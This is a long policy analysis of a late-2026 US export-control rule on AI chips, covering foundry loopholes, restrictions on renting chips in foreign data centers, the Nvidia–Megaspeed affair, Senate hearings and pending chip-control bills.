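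For the five countries, BIS exempted chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, provided the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian-owned competitor has to wait for a license. The exemption makes some sense if the worry is diversion by owners US officials know little about, but it also gives American firms a considerable commercial advantage.

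### The Malaysian order under the new rule

Before November 19, TSMC could package the unknown Malaysian designer's 27-billion-transistor chip itself and ship it without a license.

TSMC can still do the calculation, but the result no longer counts because the designer is in Malaysia. The designer's data sheet is no more useful than before. TSMC must treat the chip as an advanced AI chip even if it is really for video processing, and sending it to Malaysia requires a license. The designer can wait for that license or apply for approved status.

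A front company with a well-hidden Chinese parent could respond by moving to the Philippines, for example, which is in none of the groups BIS listed and is not one of the five countries. The table compares this company with other customers, assuming that TSMC packages the chips and ships them to the customer's own country.

| Who orders the chip | One die per package (27 billion transistors) | Two dies per package (54 billion) |
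|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned designer in Malaysia | License | License |
| Known Chinese subsidiary in the Philippines | License | License |
| Philippine-owned designer in the Philippines | No license | No license |
| Front company in the Philippines | License, but TSMC does not know it needs one | License, but TSMC does not know it needs one |

If a Philippine-owned designer places the two-die order, TSMC can't attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so it has to presume that the chip is controlled. But controlled chips need no license for the Philippines unless the buyer has a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, so the designer's chips would ship. The front company looks just like this honest designer, so its chips would ship too.

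This is the same foundry gap, but in fewer countries. In August, Moolenaar had proposed that BIS repeal the Diffusion Rule and impose a separate worldwide license requirement on foundries. BIS repealed the rule, but the changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not include the foundry requirement. For customers in places like the Philippines, BIS seems to have accepted the foundries' side of the summer's argument, that they need no license if they see no Chinese parent company.

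A front company in Taiwan would face even fewer obstacles, because it might qualify as an authorized designer. Stricter terms for that status were due to take effect in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed them to December 31, so a Taiwanese front company could use the looser terms for the new rule's first six weeks.

BIS says foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership to comply with the rule's data center control. This check is less effective against a front company with convincing paperwork.

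### What TSMC and Samsung stopped making

TSMC went further than the list of countries required. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless customers get US licenses (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules as applicable.

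TSMC also told staff to check more closely where customers operate, who their parents and major shareholders are, who packages the chips and how they are shipped. These checks extend to intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. If TSMC does this well, it could catch a front company in the Philippines or Taiwan that the rule's own tests would miss. It has a strong incentive to try because the Sophgo case is apparently still open.

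Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would suspend some shipments until licenses were granted, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). The customers named are Kunlun (the AI chip business of the search company Baidu) and ByteDance (which owns TikTok). The suspensions covered only part of what these companies buy, and the volume is unknown.

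According to a person with direct knowledge cited by Reuters, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made the chips, but it described a way to comply in which TSMC checked a Chinese design's computing power and other characteristics to see whether it fell outside the controls.

If that is right, the designers did not need the disputed reading of section 742.6, because they could use checks that BIS had written into the regulations. This fits well with Moolenaar's belief in August that foundries were following the rule. Warren and Moolenaar had both focused on whether a chip that failed the checks still needed a license, while at least some Chinese AI chips were apparently passing them.

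The chips may have been weak enough to pass honestly. But the transistor count was a poor way of finding out, as a comparison with Nvidia's A100 shows. TSMC made the A100 with a 7-nanometer process. It has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimeters of silicon, for a performance density of about 6.04. Cut out a piece of 265 square millimeters and it has a TPP of about 1,600 at the same density, which is just enough to put it in category 3A090.a. At the Malaysian die's density of 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a foundry would get:

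265 mm² × 90 million per mm² ≈ 24 billion

That is well under 30 billion, so a chip built like the A100 could be anywhere from 265 to about 333 square millimeters and still pass the transistor count, even though its performance made it controlled. Selling it to a Chinese buyer would still legally require a license, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that one was needed. A dishonest designer needed only to understate the chip's performance, as Sophgo apparently had. There is no public evidence that anyone did this again after January 2025, and TSMC may have caught such designs through the performance checks Reuters describes.

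### Renting chips instead of buying them

The largest part of the rule covers data centers. In 2009 BIS advised that the Export Administration Regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Malaysian-owned data center could therefore buy H100s and rent them to Alibaba.

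BIS regulates the shipment of a chip according to how the data center will use it, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A seller now needs a license to ship chips to any destination if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case.

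The control depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data center is. (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as covering data centers in embargoed countries.) An operator that buys chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to Alibaba above the threshold needs a license at that point. Operators that were already serving customers like Alibaba on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license "or face future export restrictions".

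"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Applicants for export licenses already calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. With the H100's TPP of roughly 15,800, the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the same total. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice as large, at up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents.

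DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP, to train its V3 model in about two months in 2024. With 760 of them, training would have taken roughly five months. The threshold therefore still allows Chinese companies to do serious research, and a company could presumably rent from several data centers at once. BIS limited this by adding together "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Unlinked data centers count separately, so renting from several of them suits a company running many small experiments better than one training a single very large model.

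The requirement also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". That is plausible, but the chips that rank videos for ByteDance can train a language model later the same day. How well the exception works therefore depends on how well the data center knows what its customer is running.

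The control seems to have had an effect within days. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). At an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 3,400 chips for a year or more than 1,100 for three years, both well above the threshold. Tencent also expected its Hunyuan model to be delayed, while Alibaba was using its own chips more.

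### Reactions and objections

Beijing warned of retaliation, The Straits Times reported. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore, one of the five countries, said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on how AI chips are used and would not allow anyone to circumvent export controls. Countries on the list have good reason to cooperate, because BIS threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under its export controls.

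The strongest industry complaint concerns chips that have little to do with AI data centers. Modern phone processors are made with processes far more advanced than 16 nanometers, so a Chinese phone maker's own chip falls under the presumption. According to 박, an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license chips for consumer phones, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the rule affects chips for cars, and cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused some non-Chinese developers' shipments while it reviewed compliance.

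A phone maker that launches a new model every year can't easily fit BIS's usual wait of about two months into its schedule. Approving trustworthy designers would reduce the problem, but the US list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese firms.

The rule also makes the approved packaging companies less useful to their customers. South Korea has six of the 24, including Samsung. 이 writes that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the counts. Many of them presumably have no connection to China. A legitimate startup in Singapore loses the same routes as a shell company there, because BIS set the restriction by country.

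BIS says that counting transistors did not give the US government enough control over who was using foreign factories. BIS wanted "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that have chips made elsewhere. License applications provide this by letting officials review the designer before the chips ship, but they also require a lot of paperwork for harmless chips.

The law firm Morrison Foerster has a different objection, that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong complaint if the agency now treated those deployments as violations. The firm also urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers.

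BIS calls the new control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems reasonable. If Alibaba may not buy an H100 for use in Malaysia because it might train a model with military uses, it makes little sense to let it rent 10,000 of them in the same building. It is harder to see why BIS waited until November 2026 to address a gap that had existed since the chip controls began.

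### What prompted the rule

The obvious explanation for the rule's timing is the controversy over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He resigned days before the rule came out, following reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a business associate at Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Johnson summarizes reports that the associate helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

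The scandal probably explains the rule's date better than its contents. The rule has 132 pages, with new thresholds, definitions and exceptions, which is too much to write in a week. BIS had twice drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule before June, and Kessler told Congress in July to expect further action on chips and AI. Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that people had generally expected some of its provisions, though not others. The scandal may have prompted BIS to issue a rule that was mostly ready, perhaps with additions.

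The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is strange wording for an agency, and it reads as though Commerce wanted either to share the credit or, more likely, to make clear whose idea the rule was. The senators had been writing to Kessler and Lutnick, but by this account neither man's staff wrote the rule.

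Months of accusations of mismanagement at BIS may have encouraged the White House and Treasury to take over. But there is no direct evidence for this, and they had their own reasons to be interested.

Diplomacy with Beijing better explains the delay. Commerce had reportedly held off on blacklisting Chinese companies earlier in the year to avoid a quarrel, and a tough chip rule in the summer would have caused one. But the administration announced this rule just as Trump was heading to Asia. Either domestic pressure had become too strong for the administration to wait, or officials thought the rule would be useful in negotiations. The second explanation is at least compatible with the rule's text, because case-by-case licensing lets Washington loosen or tighten the data center control without changing the regulations.

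The case for Congress's influence depends on which part of the rule one looks at:

- The foundry provisions deal with the Chinese subsidiaries that Banks and Kim wrote about in June, and BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in the same document, as Moolenaar had suggested in August.
- Four of the five newly restricted countries are in Southeast Asia, where Banks and Warren had asked Commerce in March to review licenses for intermediaries.
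- The data center control, the largest part, answers nothing in the June statement or letter, neither of which was about renting chips.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on November 16 as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee described the rule as being about remote access, and Moolenaar did not mention the foundries he had raised in a letter to Kessler three months earlier.

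The June letter is therefore a reasonable explanation for why a rule about data centers has a foundry section, but a weak one for why the rule exists or why it came out in November. Officials might have added the foundry section without any letters. McGuire had publicly pointed out the problem before the senators wrote, and if Politico's report about the dropped guidance is right, by June 23 Commerce had already prepared and abandoned an answer that it could return to. But two senators from different parties had made the request in writing, and the House had taken it up as well, which would have made it awkward to publish a major chip rule that left foundries out.

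## Senate hearings, the Lutnick subpoena vote and pending bills

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee authorized its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Howard Lutnick if he fails to testify on December 17. Warren and Kim had called on June 1 for him to testify, but as Democrats on a Republican-led committee they could not compel him. By December, Republicans wanted to question him too, mainly about Nvidia.

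### From June to September

Warren invited Jensen Huang to the committee's June 11 hearing on AI, but he declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. He later had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren complained that he couldn't find an hour to answer questions in public.

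On September 23, while Chinese leader Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit, Warren and Kim held a news conference with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, to demand votes on several export control bills. Warren argued that Congress should set chip policy instead of leaving it to talks between Trump and Xi that included technology executives. White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies go overseas, and that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

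Republicans had already agreed to put the bills in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But the NDAA was stalled until after the November elections. The Democrats were therefore mostly asking Republicans to move faster, and there is no sign that Republicans did.

### How Megaspeed got its chips

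A series of reports in November about Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the Singapore company Megaspeed changed the politics. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang had an affair, has ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

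Chris McGuire, who had warned about the foundry gap in May, summarizes the New York Times's reporting on how Megaspeed got its chips. In November 2023, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later, three weeks after the Commerce Department had announced tighter controls on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide.

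Megaspeed had no customers at the time, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. At roughly $30,000 each, that would buy fewer than 200 H100s. But Alibaba committed to becoming its main customer, lenders and investors provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent billions on AI chips. Sellers shipped them without a license because "on paper it was a Singapore-based company", writes McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

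Whether that was legal depends on who controlled Megaspeed. If its parent company was Singaporean, the early sales needed no license, and Megaspeed could rent the chips to Alibaba until BIS's November 2026 rule restricted this. If a company headquartered in China controlled it, the sellers needed a license, but until 2025 that requirement applied only to sellers with "knowledge" of where the buyer or its parent was headquartered. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. So even if Megaspeed was a Chinese front, Nvidia could have complied with the law as long as Nvidia did not know this and had not deliberately avoided finding out.

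Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers, where Megaspeed's staff seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Megaspeed reportedly kept getting Nvidia chips from other companies. McGuire suggests one of those companies may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US export controls do not stop Chinese firms in the United States from buying AI chips, because a domestic sale is not an export.

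Megaspeed is a poor example of the finished-chip gap. It started buying about a year and a half before that gap opened, and its suppliers treated it as Singaporean, so they did not need to argue that BIS had stopped enforcing the rule for Chinese-owned buyers. The May 31 guidance would not have helped them spot a hidden Chinese parent either. The case is more like the foundry gap, where the seller ships because it sees no Chinese parent.

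BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule may have affected the later shipments. If BIS had enforced the rule's worldwide license requirement from May 15, 2025, sellers would generally have needed a license to send large numbers of chips to Megaspeed in Southeast Asia, whoever owned it. But by then Nvidia was about to stop selling to Megaspeed.

### Why Republicans wanted Lutnick

Lutnick came under scrutiny because the Commerce Department decides which companies go on the Entity List. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) summarizes Axios's reporting that some administration officials had come to believe he was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hinted at this on television, saying that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen". Axios also reported that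 a classified memo warning about Huang's relationship had reached Lutnick.

These claims come from inside a divided administration, and some of the people making them may have wanted to shift blame. Commerce did blacklist Megaspeed in November. Its spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on chip diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). House Democrats are also looking into whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not announced any findings.

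By November 19 Scott had agreed to hold a public hearing with Lutnick and Kessler in early December. At a committee meeting that day, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Scott to also invite Bessent and question all three together. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Kennedy wanted to know what had happened at Nvidia and whether it affected national security. Scott said he would be happy to arrange it.

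The committee scheduled Lutnick for a public hearing on December 10, but he backed out. After Scott threatened to compel him, he agreed to a sworn interview behind closed doors on December 17. Later on December 2, he agreed to testify publicly on the 17th instead, according to Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the subpoena the next day, during the committee's hearing with Huang. He said Lutnick had already rescheduled once, so the committee should make sure he kept his promise. Senators approved the motion by voice vote with no audible objections. If Lutnick does not appear, Scott can issue the subpoena without going back to the committee.

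The voice vote left no record of how each senator voted, so it is hard to say how strongly Republicans supported the subpoena. Lotz and Pantazi describe the Nvidia affair as one of the few issues on which Republicans in Congress have broadly defied Trump. But this vote required little defiance, because Trump had told reporters the day before that Lutnick wanted to testify and would "do very well", and the White House had helped arrange the appearance.

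The motion also covers only Lutnick, though Kessler is probably the better witness on what BIS told chip companies between May 2025 and May 2026, because his agency wrote the guidance and would have answered their questions.

### What Huang told the committee

Huang testified for about three hours on December 3. He told Scott that he now "regretfully" believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but he did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. In his opening statement, he said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China.

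That wording leaves out customers Nvidia should have suspected, which matters because of how the regulations define knowledge. Warren accused Huang of misleading the public when he said there was no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

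Huang said that Nvidia mostly sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for data centers and cloud companies. He believed the diversion was happening at these later stages. When Andy Kim asked how Nvidia oversaw companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that the people renting it were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was a real problem. Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it learned about from recent news reports.

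This is a fair description of the supply chain, and it helps explain why a control that depends on the seller knowing the buyer's parent company catches so little. It is less convincing as a defense in Megaspeed's case, because Nvidia had certified the company and was close enough to inspect its data centers.

McGuire thinks the main purpose of the hearing was to find out how many chips had reached China or Chinese front companies. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many Megaspeed had received, and McGuire found his answers "evasive and noncommittal". Congress had the same problem in June, when nobody could say how many chips had gone through the finished-chip gap.

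### Questions about Commerce

In her opening statement, Warren said that Huang had put profits ahead of national security and that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that". Kim then said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export control rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter also testified that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Teter testified to House members in private, so the public has only Kim's account. After the hearing, Nvidia said in general terms that it complies with export control laws.

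If Kim is right, Nvidia would have had a direct way to ask what the rules meant during the year of confusion over the finished-chip gap, and Alibaba may have known what BIS was planning before smaller American server makers did. That would not prove that anyone bought chips through the gap.

The day before the hearing, Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator was also demanding Commerce's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. Warren had asked Kessler in July for BIS's letters to chip companies about licensing. A warning letter from Commerce could matter a great deal legally, because Nvidia would then find it harder to say it had no reason to suspect Megaspeed.

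Scott began by listing the ways companies get around export controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. His opening statement, as published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), mentions neither the May 31 guidance nor foundries. He did cite reports that chips were going to "Chinese owned companies", which is close to Warren and Kim's June 1 complaint. But he was describing diversion by private companies, while they were complaining about how Commerce had administered its own rules.

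### Five bills

Shortly before the hearing, Scott approved adding three export control bills to the NDAA. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The table lists these three bills and two others that members have proposed to limit chip sales.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
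|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Approved for the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (R) | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, with exporters reporting diversion | Approved for the NDAA |
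| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Schumer, Jim Risch (R), Andy Kim | Press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and apply US controls to their firms if they don't | Approved for the NDAA |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks | Make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Left out of the previous year's NDAA |
| SCALE Act | Moolenaar | Set "a clear export control standard" for chips | Not among the three bills Scott approved |

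The AI OVERWATCH Act also includes language, backed by Republican Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. BIS restricted this use in November, but the agency can repeal its rule without Congress, which it could not do with a law.

A law banning sales to Chinese companies' foreign units would also have helped with the finished-chip gap, because a server maker would have had a much weaker excuse for reading Kessler's non-enforcement instruction as permission. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have done this only if its ban covers those units as well as shipments to China. Even then, the 18-month ban would have left out the H100 and H200, which are less powerful than Blackwell chips.

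The ban would have done very little about the foundry gap. The TSMC dies that Sophgo diverted went into Huawei processors much weaker than a Blackwell chip, so a similar order would probably fall outside the ban. A ban on sales to China also wouldn't help TSMC discover that a customer in the Philippines has a hidden Chinese parent.

The Chip Security Act would be most useful against smuggling. If someone sent a server from Malaysia to Shanghai, location tracking could show that its chips had moved. But an H100 sold to Tencent's Malaysian subsidiary would be where the seller said it was, so tracking would not have revealed the finished-chip gap. Tracking is also weak for foundry orders because the customer designs the chip, and a front company ordering dies for Huawei has little reason to include a working tracker. Inventory monitoring would be more promising for those orders if it followed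 the dies from the foundry to the packaging company and on to the buyer.

The MATCH Act wouldn't have closed either gap. If it worked, it might even make the foundry gap more useful to Chinese chip designers, who would have more trouble making advanced chips at home and more reason to order them abroad. The GAIN AI Act dealt with which buyers get chips first. BIS's January rule on the H200 adopted a similar idea by making exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but such a condition helps only if the seller applies for a license.

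Moolenaar's June statement, published by the House Select Committee on China, gives only the general aim of his SCALE Act. If the bill held Chinese companies' foreign units to the same limits as their parents, it would address the finished-chip gap more directly than the other four bills. For foundries, the better solution is still the separate worldwide license requirement he proposed to BIS in August for customers they cannot vet.

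### The case against the bills

Industry groups fought the Chip Security Act in particular. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter in September asking Congress to leave the bill out of the NDAA. The groups argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology will make foreign buyers distrust it. Roll Call reported that the industry expected the bills to hold back innovation and help foreign competitors. Anthropic was an exception to the lobbying.

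The argument about trust has some merit, since a data center in Indonesia might reasonably prefer not to buy a chip that reports its location to a system Washington can audit. Huang said he expected some customers and countries to refuse Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. But on November 30 Nvidia, the industry's largest chip company, announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use that software, which can track processors for US government audits. That makes it hard for the industry to argue that tracking will drive customers away.

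The administration has mostly defended its own record. In 2025 the White House supported Nvidia's successful campaign to keep the GAIN AI Act out of that year's NDAA. After the December 3 hearing, another White House spokesperson said the administration had been "very consistent" that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". If that is true, a ban on Blackwell sales would change little for now, but it would stop Trump from offering those chips to Beijing in a trade deal, which is presumably Banks's aim and may be a drawback for the White House.

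Nvidia also has less to lose than it did a year ago. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

After the hearing, Banks told a defense conference in California that the hearing had "made the case" for passing the bills now, and that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. The survey he cited found that a slightly smaller share, 57%, supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The survey's 64% figure is for a broader question about whether trade policy should put preventing a Chinese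 military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad.

### June or the Nvidia affair

The Lutnick subpoena vote came about almost entirely because of the Nvidia affair. On June 8, Warren asked Scott for a hearing with Lutnick and Bessent, and there is no sign that he acted on the request over the summer. By November 19, he had agreed to bring in Lutnick and was willing to invite Bessent. Warren was still asking for much the same thing, but Republicans now had their own reasons to want it, which concerned Megaspeed and Huang.

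The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, before the June episode. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the NDAA by July 15. That was about four months before the reports on Nvidia and five weeks after his letter with Kim about foundries. The June episode may have helped him make his case, but he had been pushing similar legislation since the year before.

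The Nvidia affair made the bills much more likely to survive. Negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act the previous year under pressure from Nvidia and the White House, and could have dropped these bills too. In late November Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that Warren and several Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if his party's interest faded under pressure from Trump. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that a bill might get a veto-proof majority.

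After the reports appeared, Warren and Banks issued a joint statement in November urging Commerce to "close export control loopholes" and recalling their March letter about Nvidia's licenses. They may have cited that letter rather than the June documents simply because they had signed it together, but neither of the June documents. But the March letter was also about smuggling and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, as are the Megaspeed allegations, and it foreshadowed the December hearing better than anything the senators wrote in June.
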